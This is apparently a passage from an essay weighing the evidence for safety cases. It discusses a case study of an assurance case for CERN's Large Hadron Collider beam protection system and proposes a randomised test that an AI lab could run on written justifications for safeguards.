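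*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases for AI, as writing that there is "little empirical evidence" that they are effective. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners think they are. The practitioners may be right, but people who have spent months on a document have a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

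A recent case study, *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), tried to measure the benefits of writing an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. If a beam becomes unstable, the system has to steer it safely into a large graphite block within 400 millionths of a second. Four people worked from public documents for about three months to produce the case, a diagram with 506 parts, including 105 possible reasons to doubt that the protection would work.

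Experts at CERN checked the list and dismissed only one doubt as irrelevant. Ten of the relevant ones weren't covered in detail in the public documents. Viger and colleagues also calculated that they had found 94% of the relevant doubts, but that figure leaves out any that both they and CERN missed.

The result suggests that building a structured argument can reveal gaps in a set of documents. That would be useful for AI labs, whose outside critics usually have only the documents. The result is weaker evidence that CERN's engineers learned anything, since they may have dealt with the ten doubts in internal files. The collider had been running for years, so the exercise came too late to influence the original design. Three of the authors work for a company that specialises in assurance cases, and three others work at CERN. Nobody tried another method for comparison, and three months with an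 ordinary checklist might have turned up the same ten doubts.

### How far this applies to AI labs

Most of these experiments used people with little at stake, often students, who made a judgement in an hour. Someone deciding whether to release a frontier model must think about colleagues, shares in the company and a rival's launch. These pressures could make the person more careful than a student, or much better at finding reasons to go ahead. The studies of car experts, advertising staff and a working organisation are closer to real decisions, but the people in them weren't deciding whether to release something that could harm the public.

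None of these studies compared a company's decisions with and without a required argument. Habli and colleagues doubt that managers would pay to do the same safety work twice for such a comparison. They also argue that safety cases should be compared with the best other use of the same effort, not just tested for any effect, because safety cases certainly use money and effort that could go into other safety work.

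An AI lab could run an easier test, because it makes many small decisions about safeguards and a one-page justification doesn't take long to write. It could randomly choose 50 of 100 planned measures and require staff to write down the alternatives and drawbacks before anyone approves them. The lab would then compare how often plans changed in each group. If 10% changed without the written justification and 30% changed with it, the difference would be fairly clear, but a rise from 10% to 15% could easily be chance.

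A plan can change without improving, so outside reviewers would have to judge the final versions without knowing which plans had come with a page. The lab would also have to stop staff from using the new questions on the other 50 plans, which might be difficult if staff found the questions helpful.
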